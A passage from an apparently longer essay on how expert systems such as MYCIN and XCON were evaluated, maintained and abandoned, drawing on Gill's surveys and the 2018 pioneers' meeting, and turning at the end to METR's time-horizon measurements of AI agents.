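A correct diagnosis far down a long list is of limited use. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* reports that the rate of correct diagnoses fell to about 35 to 45 per cent when only the top five or ten suggestions were counted. A doctor who investigated every suggestion would expose patients to needless risk. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs for physicians who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. As with MYCIN, the safest user already knew a good deal about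 the answer. The journal published the study with an editorial by Kassirer, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (1994), which included the field's grade, a C, in its title.

Unlike the Pittsburgh team, the researchers did not limit the test to diseases that the programs contained. *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Berner, Jackson and Algina, 1996), a follow-up on the same 105 cases, recorded separately whether the right diagnosis was in a program's knowledge base and whether it appeared on the program's list. This distinguishes cases where the knowledge base lacked the disease from cases where it contained the disease but the program failed to recognise it.

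Other researchers got different results with the same products. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a review that pooled many studies, put Meditel's rate of correct diagnoses at 81 per cent and the other three products' rates between 62 and 68 per cent. The studies of Iliad varied so much that the confidence interval for its average ran from 38 to 86 per cent. A program's measured accuracy depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose.

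### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The MYCIN team had largely stopped developing the program's infectious disease rules by 1977 and gave them up in 1978, before the blinded result appeared in print. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of the team's book, the team originally intended to test the program on hospital wards but never did.

Lack of funding was one reason. Medical funding agencies wanted a finished program for hospitals, and the team could not convince other agencies that it needed to do medical and AI research together. After three years of support from the US National Institutes of Health, the team found funding only for the AI research. Its medical collaborators were also moving on.

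The program was also impractical. It ran only in the programming language Interlisp, on computers that hospital wards and doctors' offices did not have, and the team did not want to rewrite it. A consultation usually required typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, even though some of the answers were already stored on other computers in the same building. The number of questions rose as the knowledge base grew. The developers thought doctors would rather phone a specialist, and that the program would not be cost-effective for a subject as narrow as meningitis and blood infections.

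The team also seldom met the doctors it was designing for. Doctors at a teaching hospital like Stanford's either did not need help with antibiotics or did not want it, so the team ended up designing for doctors outside the universities. It had believed that people would adopt any program that solved an important problem well, a view it called the "better mousetrap" theory and in retrospect considered naive.

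The MYCIN team's account does not support the popular view that the program stayed out of hospitals mainly because of rejection by doctors or fear of lawsuits. Doctors on the wards never had the chance to reject it, and the team brings up liability to explain why a doctor would want to understand the advice before acting on it. But the account comes from the developers, and without a ward trial their view that doctors would have disliked all the typing remained a guess.

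### From good advice to useful advice

The MYCIN team divided the path from first design to general release into nine stages. The fourth was a formal test of the program's advice, a stage only a few expert systems had reached. The fifth was a test of whether the intended users would accept the program, and *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that essentially no expert system had undergone such a test.

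In all three trials, someone had examined the patient and written up the findings before the program received them. INTERNIST-1 users then had to translate the findings into a special vocabulary of about 3,550 terms. A doctor entering details during a busy shift might omit an important finding or make a mistake that the program would not catch. McCarthy once deliberately told MYCIN that a sample from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus, and the program accepted it.

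The 1979 trial also set no time limit, so it could not show whether a doctor treating an emergency would have time to answer MYCIN's questions. Its judges rated only the choice of drugs. MYCIN's advice for McCarthy's cholera patient might well have passed by that standard, because the antibiotic was suitable and the fatal error was leaving out fluids. Since every patient had meningitis, the trial did not test how MYCIN would handle a disease outside its rules.

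None of the trials measured whether patients did better when their doctors used a program. The MYCIN team had considered patient outcomes and rejected them as a standard, because some patients die despite the best treatment and others recover despite the wrong drug. That makes survival a poor test of a single prescription, but it is less of a problem when comparing two large groups of patients, one treated with the program's help and one without, because luck would tend to even out between them. Such a comparison required doctors who were using the program, and MYCIN had none.

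## The case history of XCON and the cost of upkeep

Unlike MYCIN, XCON reached its intended users. The computer maker DEC began using it on customers' orders in January 1980 and was still extending it seven years later. XCON's history therefore covers years of regular use while the subject matter kept changing, which the medical trials could not cover.

### A computer made to order

DEC let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. In 1979 an order for its VAX-11/780 computer could include any of about 420 components, and a typical system contained about 90. Working by hand, DEC's technical editors checked that the parts were compatible, added any that were missing and decided where each one went in the cabinets. This process had become a bottleneck.

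*R1* (McDermott, 1980), a technical report on the program, gives examples of what an editor had to know. Circuit boards sat in mounting frames called backplanes, and a box had room for five small backplanes. A large backplane could usually replace two small ones, but not the second and third, because those two drew power from different regulators. The editor also needed about eight facts about each component, such as its voltage, or more than 3,300 in all. Much of the knowledge about how parts fitted together existed only in the experts' heads.

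DEC had tried several times to write a conventional program for the job and failed each time. McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who warned of an AI winter), thought the task involved too much knowledge for ordinary programming tools. As McDermott recalled in *The Formative Years*, a history of the project, he and a colleague proposed an expert system in December 1978. The responsible manager would not pay for one, so they offered to build a small prototype first. McDermott called the program R1, and DEC called it XCON.

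### From demonstration to daily use

The prototype had about 250 rules and took about three months of work. In April 1979 McDermott demonstrated it to about 60 people at DEC. It configured simple orders correctly, but nobody in the audience was convinced that it could grow to handle really complex ones. DEC agreed to support further work anyway. From the prototype's mistakes on harder orders, McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By the end of September it had about 750 rules, with twice as many for special situations as for the basic task.

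DEC tested the program that autumn on its 50 most recent orders, so the sample wasn't chosen to suit it. Six experts examined every configuration, spending eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. After each batch of ten, McDermott and a DEC engineer fixed the faults. XCON made 12 mistakes, so it configured at least 38 of the 50 orders (76 per cent) correctly. This just met McDermott's commitment to deliver a program that got at least 75 per cent right.

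All but two of the mistakes were in details finer than human editors normally worked out. If only those two count, XCON got at least 96 per cent of the same orders right. An accuracy figure for XCON therefore means little unless we know which mistakes it counts.

After the test, people at DEC expected XCON to reach at least 90 per cent accuracy soon, but from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the typed input, and reports made in error. Only the first three were faults in XCON. Assuming no order had more than one report, these faults affected about 24 per cent of orders. That matches the proportion in the test if each of the 12 mistakes there was in a different order.

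The test had thus predicted XCON's performance in use fairly well. Expecting 90 per cent meant assuming that fixing 12 mistakes would prevent most of the later ones. McDermott's explanation was that XCON had met only a tiny fraction of possible orders, so its knowledge was still very incomplete. The close match was partly luck, however, because McDermott's team had rewritten the program in the meantime and the average order had become more complex.

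Daily use also revealed that the builders had misunderstood part of the job. About a fifth of orders lacked a necessary component, and one of the main reasons for building XCON was to add whatever was missing. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that adding these parts made XCON less useful. When an order was incomplete, the factory assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so a diagram that included the missing parts did not help with assembly. The developers changed XCON to configure such orders a second time, leaving out any component that needed a missing part. The original diagrams were correct, so checking them for errors would not have revealed this problem.

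The second pass took about 50 new rules. Two other new abilities, following a customer's special requirements and planning the layout of a room, took about 100 each. Filling the gaps exposed by the problem reports took roughly another 100. Most of the program's growth in the second half of 1980 therefore came from new demands, and less than a third came from correcting existing abilities.

### Handing the program over

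At first McDermott fixed the rules himself on monthly visits. DEC then set up a group of 12 people to take over: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain and develop the program, and three to fit it into the company's procedures. The five programmers each needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5, the language the rules were written in.

*R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside DEC, reports that the group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie-Mellon before it could maintain XCON. Most of the group were engineers with no expertise in AI. Although they had the rules, they still had to learn both the language and the knowledge engineer's job. XCON had about 1,000 rules by the time they took over.

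DEC later added XSEL, a program that helped sales staff put together an order and then passed it to XCON. Carnegie-Mellon again did the early design, and DEC again had to train people to maintain it, because XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system. DEC then set up a formal training programme of a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship, so preparing one maintainer took about a year, as the first handover had.

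Polit thought maintenance probably accounted for the largest share of an expert system's cost. A buyer who budgeted only for the knowledge engineers who wrote the first rules would have left that cost out. McDermott's 750-rule version took less than one person-year to develop, not counting the time DEC's own staff put in. The 12-person group that took it over did at least 12 times as much work in a year.

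### Why changes became harder

McDermott's report of April 1980 concluded that refining and extending a rule-based system was "quite easy". *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) found that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change. It had grown to 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or about 12 per working day. Five programmers, the number DEC had assigned in 1980, would each have had to change more than two rules a day. If half the rules in the 850-rule version of December 1980 had changed every year, the whole group would have had to make fewer than two changes a day.

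As XCON grew, each change could also affect more rules. A program with *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of *n*.

| Date | Rules (approximate) | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979, demonstration | 250 | 31,125 |
| September 1979, version delivered in 1980 | 750 | 280,875 |
| June 1980, after the first rewrite | 500 | 124,750 |
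| December 1980 | 850 | 360,825 |
| About 1981, DEC's takeover | 1,000 | 499,500 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | 3,123,750 |
| 1987 | 6,200 | 19,216,900 |

Between delivery and 1987, the number of rules grew about eightfold and the number of possible pairs of rules about 68-fold. The second figure counts every possible pair, so it is an upper limit on the pairs an engineer might have to consider, because most pairs of rules never interact. XCON's developers divided the job into subtasks, such as filling a cabinet or assigning a power supply, and each rule normally applied only during its own subtask. If 6,200 rules fell into 100 equal groups and interacted only within them, an engineer would have 189,100 pairs to consider, about one per cent of all possible pairs.

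But the groups of rules were not independent, because each subtask started from the previous one's results. XCON used forward chaining, working from the parts on the order towards a finished layout. On each cycle, the engine found all the rules whose conditions matched the current state of the layout, chose one and applied it. This changed the layout and therefore which rules matched next. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, and XCON did not undo earlier ones, so each rule had to apply at the right moment.

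*Configuration Expert Systems* (Neumann, 1988), an outside analysis of several such programs, gives one of XCON's rules in plain English. In outline, if XCON is assigning power supplies, the cabinet has room for one, no power supply is available and the voltage is known, XCON adds a suitable power supply to the order. Suppose DEC introduces a cabinet with a built-in power supply, and an engineer writes a new rule that records it as available. If the new rule applies first, the old rule no longer matches and XCON correctly adds nothing. If the old rule applies first, XCON adds an unnecessary power supply to the customer's order. Both rules are sensible, and reading either one alone would not reveal the fault.

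The engineer can fix this by adding a condition that makes the old rule wait. Neumann summarises a study of XCON's code that found many such tricks for forcing rules into a particular order, which made it increasingly hard to ensure that a new rule would apply at the right time. Some rules also served more than one situation, so an engineer changing one could not be sure of its original purpose. Clancey had found that MYCIN's rules also lacked the reasons behind them. In XCON, the missing reasons slowed the engineers who maintained the program.

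### Two rewrites

McDermott's team had already rewritten the program once. In the first half of 1980, four people at Carnegie-Mellon reduced its 750 rules to about 500, although the new version could do slightly more. They removed about 150 rules by finding duplicates, replacing several special cases with one general rule and simplifying the program's strategies. A new version of the programming language made others unnecessary. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece was unavoidable but tended to produce a convoluted program, and predicted that XCON would need at least one more rewrite.

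The next one required a new language, RIME. Neumann explains that RIME let developers assign rules to a "problem space", corresponding to a subtask, and give that space a standard method. One method, simplified, had four steps: propose possible actions, eliminate the unsuitable ones, apply what remains, and check whether to repeat the process or leave the subtask. Templates limited the forms rules could take. In the power supply example, a rule against adding an unnecessary unit would belong to the elimination step, which comes before the unit goes on the order, so the engineer would not have to invent a condition to control the timing.

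Soloway and colleagues assessed whether this successor, called XCON-in-RIME, could be easier to maintain than XCON. DEC was still writing it, so they could judge its potential but could not yet compare years of upkeep. A stronger test would have had engineers make the same product changes in both versions, then compared the time they took and the mistakes they introduced. Even if XCON-in-RIME had done very well on that test, DEC would still have had just as many new products to describe.

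Later accounts described the problem in more dramatic terms. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, called XCON's maintenance a "nightmare", though they were also presenting their own alternative. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes from Middlesex University, says that expensive rewriting was needed "to restore the operation of the system". That suggests XCON had stopped working, but the 1987 assessment found its performance satisfactory. DEC was paying for the rewrite so that it could keep changing the program.

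### A success that needed constant work

XCON is good evidence that an expert system could scale in at least two of the senses that matter here. It handled many more cases, and it went from configuring one computer model to configuring all the VAX-11 models DEC made in the United States and some other machines. According to Neumann, its database held about 20,000 parts by 1988. The number of parts had grown nearly 50-fold since 1979, while the number of rules had grown about eightfold. Years later, the journal editorial *Special issue configuration design* still called configuration an early success for AI and XCON one of its most famous examples.

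The Middlesex University notes say that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and that people reckoned it was saving DEC $25 million a year. The accuracy figure is hard to compare with the 1979 test, where XCON scored 76 or 96 per cent depending on which mistakes were counted. If orders arrived at a steady rate from 1980 to 1986, the claimed saving comes to about $2,200 an order. The saving is an estimate because nobody could observe what DEC would have spent without XCON.

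Even so, a saving of that size could have paid for a great deal of upkeep. A hundred maintainers at an assumed $100,000 each would have used $10 million of it. XCON could therefore be both very hard to maintain and a good investment. But the benefit depended on continued spending on upkeep, because a configurator cannot process orders for new products until someone adds those products to it.

It is less clear how much of that cost was due to expert systems in particular. Engineers at AT&T faced the same problem with telephone equipment. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reported that some AT&T products changed almost as fast as DEC's, and cited DEC's own estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the product knowledge in XCON changed each year. A configuration program of any design would have had to keep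 up with those changes.

The rules made it harder to make each change safely. The AT&T team built its configurator, PROSE, around descriptions of the products and what they could contain, and its software flagged many contradictions when engineers entered new knowledge. The team said this made upkeep much easier, but it was describing its own system and had an interest in making XCON's approach look harder.

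Most of the evidence about XCON also comes from people who built it or worked for the company that owned it. They could count rules and orders reliably, and their admissions of problems are especially credible, because McDermott had little to gain from reporting complaints about 40 per cent of orders, and DEC had little to gain from saying that its best-known AI program was becoming hard to change. The figures for accuracy and savings need more caution, because they served DEC and an industry that used XCON to sell its products.

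DEC's account cannot show how often such a project would succeed elsewhere. DEC had unusually close ties with university AI laboratories, which had bought its computers throughout the 1970s, and Carnegie-Mellon built the prototype before DEC agreed to fund anything. The team was also lucky in its choice of where to start. It almost began with the PDP-11, an older DEC line with more than ten times as many components and less definite rules for combining them. McDermott believed that if it had, DEC would probably never have adopted the program. XCON became famous because it survived, while most of the early commercial systems in Gill's survey did not thrive.

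## Surveys and recollections of what became of the first commercial systems

The best evidence about what happened to expert systems less well known than XCON comes from Gill. Starting from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, Gill used a telephone survey to locate an important subset of them and gathered detailed information on each. About a third of these systems, which dated from the early and mid-1980s, were still thriving by 1992, but companies had abandoned most of them or let them fall into disuse. If the losses came at a steady rate, about a fifth of the remaining systems disappeared each year, and half were gone in a little over three years.

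The survival rate for all the systems companies started was probably lower than the rate in Gill's sample. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes that sample as systems that people had initially reported as successes. A project that died as a prototype was unlikely to get into the catalogue. A telephone survey is also more likely to reach a company that still runs its system or employs someone who remembers it. On the other hand, many early systems needed special machines, and later ones that ran on ordinary company computers may have lasted longer. Companies also drop ordinary programs, and without a comparison group of those, nobody can say how many of the losses were specific to expert systems.

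### Why companies stopped using them

Gill concluded that the most significant causes of these systems' short lives were managerial, not a failure to meet technical or economic goals. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed.

Users can have good reasons to reject a program that works. In a second study of systems from the same period, *Expert Systems Usage* (1996), Gill tested the idea, from research on job design, that people want control and variety in their work as well as better results. How a system changed its users' tasks was significantly related to whether they were still using it years later. The boiler firm's telephone staff, for example, might once have diagnosed leaks themselves. With the program, they would read questions from a screen and type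 answers such as "yes", which would make the job duller even if customers got better answers.

Nurminen and his co-authors saw something similar at Nokia, where they helped to develop eight expert systems from 1986 and followed them for over a decade. One was a project planner that could schedule tasks automatically, but its users mostly moved tasks by hand because this gave them more flexibility. The team concluded that experts wanted to stay in control and to understand a solution before accepting it. Less experienced users cared less about this, as long as the program's answers were fully correct.

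### How many systems were in use

Researchers who tried to count working expert systems got very different totals. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 in use. Mingers and Adlam (1989) looked for "real" working systems and found few reports of any. Both studies searched publications, so the gap cannot be due to one counting papers while the other visited companies.

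Timing explains part of the difference. In the larger survey, 97 per cent of the papers had appeared since 1986, and the search continued for four years after Mingers and Adlam published their survey. Mingers and Adlam also tried to separate systems in actual use from the prototypes and demonstrators that many organisations had built in the early 1980s. Other lists were less strict. Bruce Buchanan (1986), one of the developers of DENDRAL, listed about sixty systems but combined those in field tests with those in routine use.

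A paper records that a system was in use at the time of writing, and companies have little reason to publish another when they switch it off. Nurminen and colleagues point out that most published descriptions cover either prototypes or systems that have been in use for only a short time. If the 440 systems survived at the rate Gill found, only about 150 would have been thriving five years later.

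Publications also miss systems that companies keep secret, and Mingers and Adlam warned that a lack of reports did not mean a lack of systems. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins tried to get around this in *Expert systems in UK business*. They approached 15 organisations that they expected to have interesting experience, and visited 14. The most experienced companies had 8 to 12 systems in operation, and a slightly larger group had 2 to 5. Some well-known companies had not yet put any into business use. Since the consultants had picked promising companies, the typical British firm presumably had fewer systems.

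Even these visits gave only a partial view. Staff could say less about a project the closer it came to giving their company a competitive advantage, so the consultants heard mostly about the simplest applications. They left out banks because they thought banks were not ready to talk.

The gloomiest findings came from *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey that started from UK organisations instead of from systems. It found that these organisations made very little use of expert systems, often only in routine roles, although the consultancy Butler Cox (1987) had earlier told senior managers that the technology was "an opportunity for business now".

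These results can all be correct, so a vendor and a sceptic could each quote an accurate figure that supports their view. Imagine 1,000 companies. In 1987, 50 of them each put two expert systems into use and publish a paper about each system. Five years later, 34 of the systems are still running, in 30 companies. A researcher who counts papers finds 100 working systems. Another who telephones the owners finds that about a third of the systems have survived, and one who sends a questionnaire to all 1,000 companies finds that 3 per cent use expert systems.

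### Whether poor management or brittleness was to blame

Gill's explanation does not rule out McCarthy's argument that expert systems were brittle, because a system could meet its technical goals and still have a technical weakness that later ended its use. A company usually sets such goals for the version it is about to receive, while brittleness appears later, when someone tries to extend the program or gives it an unfamiliar case. XCON, for example, met its accuracy target in 1979 but was hard to change by 1987.

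RFT, one of the Nokia systems, had a problem that fits both explanations. It was a program for designing radio circuits, mainly for mobile phones. Its developers wanted to collect design rules from experienced engineers for less experienced colleagues elsewhere to use. Building a prototype was relatively easy, but updating and maintaining the rules became a problem. A manager could call this a failed handover from development to maintenance, while McCarthy could have said the system was hard to extend.

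Losing developers also has a technical side, because the damage depends on how easily someone else can take over the program. If the rules interact in ways that nobody wrote down, a resignation can leave a company with a system that no one dares to change. User acceptance may have a technical side too, since people who have seen a program give absurd advice have good reason to stop consulting it.

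Other cases fit only one explanation. Nokia's DXCON configured several hundred deliveries of telephone exchanges in the 1990s, and the company stopped using it when that business became less important, so better rules would not have kept it in use. CabCon, which designed cables, had technical problems instead. Its rules could not produce the variety of cables customers needed, and without a graphical interface, engineers found it clumsy to correct the designs by hand. It never got beyond limited, mainly experimental use.

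Research inside other companies also complicates the managerial explanation. Nurminen and colleagues summarise a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, which found no evidence that success depended on managers' support. The difficulty of the problem did not seem to matter either, although it might have been expected to if brittleness were decisive. The importance of the problem and the characteristics of the developers did matter. However, most of the DuPont systems were very small and built by one person. Another study they summarise found that insufficient resources for maintenance were among the main causes of failure at a single company.

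Differences in system size probably explain some of the disagreement about maintenance. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins considered maintenance a serious responsibility, but far less of a burden than for large conventional business programs. The systems they saw had typically taken between three person-months and two person-years to build. At the other extreme, Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum meeting in 2018 that DEC had spent $2.7 million a year maintaining XCON, in 1987 dollars. That was a good bargain if XCON really saved $25 million a year, but few companies had such an expensive problem to solve.

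It is also uncertain whether some of the surviving systems still counted as expert systems. When the Nokia team looked back at RFT, the part still in use was its graphical interface for drawing circuits. The project planner had shifted from automation to visual display, and in almost all the projects the developers had cut back the advanced AI parts. Of the eight systems in regular use, only MATIAS, which analysed applications for Finnish farm loans, had relied successfully on if-then rules. Much of its knowledge already existed in written policies, yet its few thousand rules were difficult to maintain.

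The Nokia team chose its most influential and widely used systems, so its results cannot be used to estimate a survival rate. They do show one way brittle programs can remain useful. Most supported engineers who could fill the gaps themselves, so a change in the products did not always require a change in the program.

Gill's findings therefore fit the brittleness account fairly well. Brittle systems needed continual attention from skilled people, and managers decided whether to keep paying for it. But about a third of the systems thrived with the same kind of technology, so brittleness alone did not make a system fail.

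Gill's list of causes depends on what people said about their own companies. A developer interviewed by telephone had an obvious motive to blame management when a program ended, and a manager might have blamed the users. Other surveys had the same weakness. *Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management* surveyed 74 knowledge engineers about the benefits of expert systems in their organisations, so many of them were judging their own work.

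### The pioneers' explanations in 2018

The pioneers who met at the Computer History Museum still disagreed about the decline decades later. They talked mostly about the companies that sold expert systems, whereas Gill had studied the systems that companies used. A customer could keep using a program after its vendor had closed, so the vendors and the systems may have failed for different reasons.

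Several participants blamed poor management. Feigenbaum said that AI was too little known in the early 1980s to attract the best business people, and that IntelliCorp had gone through a string of chief executives in a few years. Peter Friedland, also formerly of IntelliCorp, thought that a leader as good as Oracle's Larry Ellison could have kept any of their companies alive. But Brad Allen of Inference Corporation noted that people with similar academic backgrounds had been very successful in databases and networking. Harmon added that the vendors of tools for personal computers and mainframes were not academics, yet their market faded at about the same time. Bad management may explain why a particular company failed, but it doesn't explain well why nearly all of them did.

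Harmon thought too few customers wanted large expert systems. Lenat and Friedland disagreed, and Lenat doubted that anyone else in the room would agree with Harmon. Most of the people there had built or sold these products, so their disagreement is not strong evidence that the customers existed.

Allen's recollection gives Harmon some support. In the month after Inference shipped its product, it took in revenue at a rate of a million dollars a month. Allen called this "an illusion", because the buyers were all early adopters and heavy federal spending had given vendors a distorted picture of the market. After trying the technology, the buyers decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. The early sales reflected how many organisations wanted to find out about expert systems, and far fewer went on to depend on them.

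Feigenbaum described a "giant wall" between the research groups that tried expert systems and the departments that ran a company's main computers. When he suggested adding the programming language Lisp to Shell's main computer, the manager in charge thought he was crazy. Brian McCune, who had built systems for the military, said that business customers typically wanted to recoup their investment within a year, and doubted that the industry had ever learned to calculate that return for them.

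Some projects did make money. Denny Brown recalled one at Procter & Gamble with an audited twofold return in its first two years. But he added that such projects required Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI, and that getting the knowledge was difficult. In 1987, the head of Fujitsu's laboratories had given Feigenbaum a similar message for Americans: "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

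Reid Smith suggested that the vendors' tools had not helped much with this, the hardest part of the work. Feigenbaum agreed that the companies had been "selling reasoning, not answers", although he had argued since the 1970s that a program's power came mainly from its knowledge. Lenat thought the tools were also too complicated for the people who bought them. Friedland said a one-month training course was not enough, and compared expert systems to SAP's business software, whose customers might spend three or four times its purchase price on installation.

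Together, these explanations suggest a plausible sequence. Curiosity and government money produced the early sales, and then the buyers found that an empty shell still needed knowledge, which only scarce and expensive people could supply. Few had a problem valuable enough to justify that cost, so few bought more. This account is compatible with Harmon's explanation that demand was lacking, since customers may have wanted the answers but not at that price.

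Memories more than thirty years old need some checking. At the 2018 meeting, Harmon said that a market is closing when fewer vendors come to conferences, and that this had happened with expert systems. Yet in 1990, when several vendors had already been lost, his own newsletter, from Cutter Information Corp., was still optimistic. It estimated that vendors had sold about 4,500 medium-sized tools and 237 mainframe tools in 1989, more than a third below its forecasts of 7,000 and 400.

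People can also exaggerate success stories when they retell them. Brown said he liked to tell people that the program for detecting fraud among car dealers had returned twice its cost eight months before deployment. But the team had tested it on a dealer that had already gone bankrupt, so the test showed only what the lender might have saved.

### Warnings before the decline

Predictions made before the decline are free of hindsight. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is a transcript of the 1984 panel at which Drew McDermott described a possible AI winter. His Yale colleague Roger Schank worried that large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had only read a book on the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, whose presidents would then complain to senior Defense Department officials and endanger research funding.

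B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought people assumed existing systems needed only "more of the same", perhaps 30,000 rules on faster machines. He said analysing knowledge was hard to teach, so some people would build interesting systems with a tool and others would fail with it. Lenat and Friedland said something similar in 2018, and his account makes it less likely that they invented the shortage of skill afterwards to excuse their companies.

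Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and a shakeout among expert system companies, with enough successes to keep people interested. The shakeout came in 1987 and 1988. John McDermott, XCON's creator, was more optimistic. He argued that disappointed customers would become better informed instead of turning away, as long as a reasonable fraction of systems proved useful. The companies in Harmon's 1990 review that were increasing their commitment fit this prediction, but in Allen's recollection, many of Inference's early customers did not.

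The organisers had asked the panel to discuss what might go wrong, so it is not surprising that some of the warnings came true. The panellists talked at length about inflated expectations and the shortage of trained people, but did not discuss the important question of who would keep the systems up to date.

During questions, an audience member asked for examples of successful working systems from the previous five years, apart from XCON, and said, "I don't see any." McDermott named three from other companies, called ACE, CATS-1 and the Drilling Advisor. He had heard that the people who worked with them found them valuable, but he did not know how regularly the companies used them or how much money they saved. He correctly predicted that the list would be much longer in a few years. But the longer list did not show which systems people used, so Gill had to telephone their owners to find out.

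## Measurements across successive AI models, and whether the comparison still holds

Expert systems ran short of knowledge because people had to write it down. A language model acquires most of its knowledge by training on text, and a new model can be better at many subjects at once without customers writing rules. If this difference matters enough, a buyer can learn little about agents from what happened to XCON and the systems in Gill's survey.

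### The case that learning changes the comparison

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that large language models (LLMs) succeeded exactly where expert systems had to fail. If human-readable rules fully described what a model does, those rules would amount to an expert system. But expert systems have proved weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist and that the models' most valuable abilities must be ones that rules cannot capture.

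Cheng thinks much human skill is like this. A butcher's best cut depends on the angle of the wrist, the gap between the bones and the force of the previous stroke, and each of these affects the others. On this view, more interviews and more rules would never have captured such a skill, but a model can store it in its numerical weights.

The proof holds only if every possible rule set is weaker than language models, including rule sets far too long for anyone to write, but history shows this only for the ones people managed to write. The more modest conclusion that models can pick up skills specialists use but cannot state would still separate agents from expert systems. MYCIN's physicians often could not give reasons for rules they followed, but a model trained on many examples of their decisions might not need the reasons.

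Advocates also point to the pace of improvement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study of the AI company Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up.

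Others think that people still supply the knowledge, but at a different point. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) write that the human contribution "relocates" as systems learn more, mostly to places that current measurements miss. They doubt that benchmark curves can show whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or only the result of larger budgets.

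In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) call experts' step-by-step reasoning a core bottleneck in the later stages of training, because experts who write alone skip the steps they find obvious. They propose bringing back the knowledge engineer, who questions the expert aloud. In a test on fiction writing, three AI models rated 20 samples from such conversations and 20 that the same expert had written alone. The conversation samples scored 4.80 for naturalness and the written ones 1.30, although the written ones contained more information.

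Zou and Xu were themselves the pair in the test, and the ratings concern the text, not how well a model performed after training on it. Even so, they describe a much easier job than their predecessors had. An hour of conversation produced 10 to 20 samples in ordinary language, and nobody had to fit them into thousands of existing rules. A developer can also train one model on such samples and sell it to every customer, whereas DEC had to pay for XCON's rules by itself.

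### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the time people need rises. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon means that a model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

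Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Using the first version of the measure, METR had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or a little over threefold growth a year.

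Forecasters rely heavily on this trend. Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers no existing benchmark better for projecting progress up to very capable AI. It also cites Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, who wrote in 2025 that many people first encountered the argument for AI's importance through this measure.

A buyer usually needs much better than even odds. As a rough illustration, suppose the odds of success equal the model's horizon divided by the length of the task, a simple version of METR's curve. A model with a 27-hour horizon then has even odds on a 27-hour task. For an 80 per cent chance of success, or odds of four to one, the task can last at most 6.75 hours, and for 99 per cent, about 16 minutes. The true limits depend on how steep each model's curve is.

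The horizon also does not show whether a model completes every task half of the time or completes the same half of the tasks every time. In the second case, a user could learn to avoid the failures by not giving the agent those tasks.

The long tasks that matter most for the newest models are the hardest to time. For an earlier version of the task set, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was still 2.3 times the central estimate. If METR's estimates for all tasks were twice the true times, every horizon would be double its true length, but the doubling time would not change. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon. It can still be wrong if the errors grow with task length, and METR found it somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

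That choice favours work whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers during training. It warned that progress in other work might not have sped up as much. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Kinniment and her co-authors say that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

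### Horizons on companies' own work

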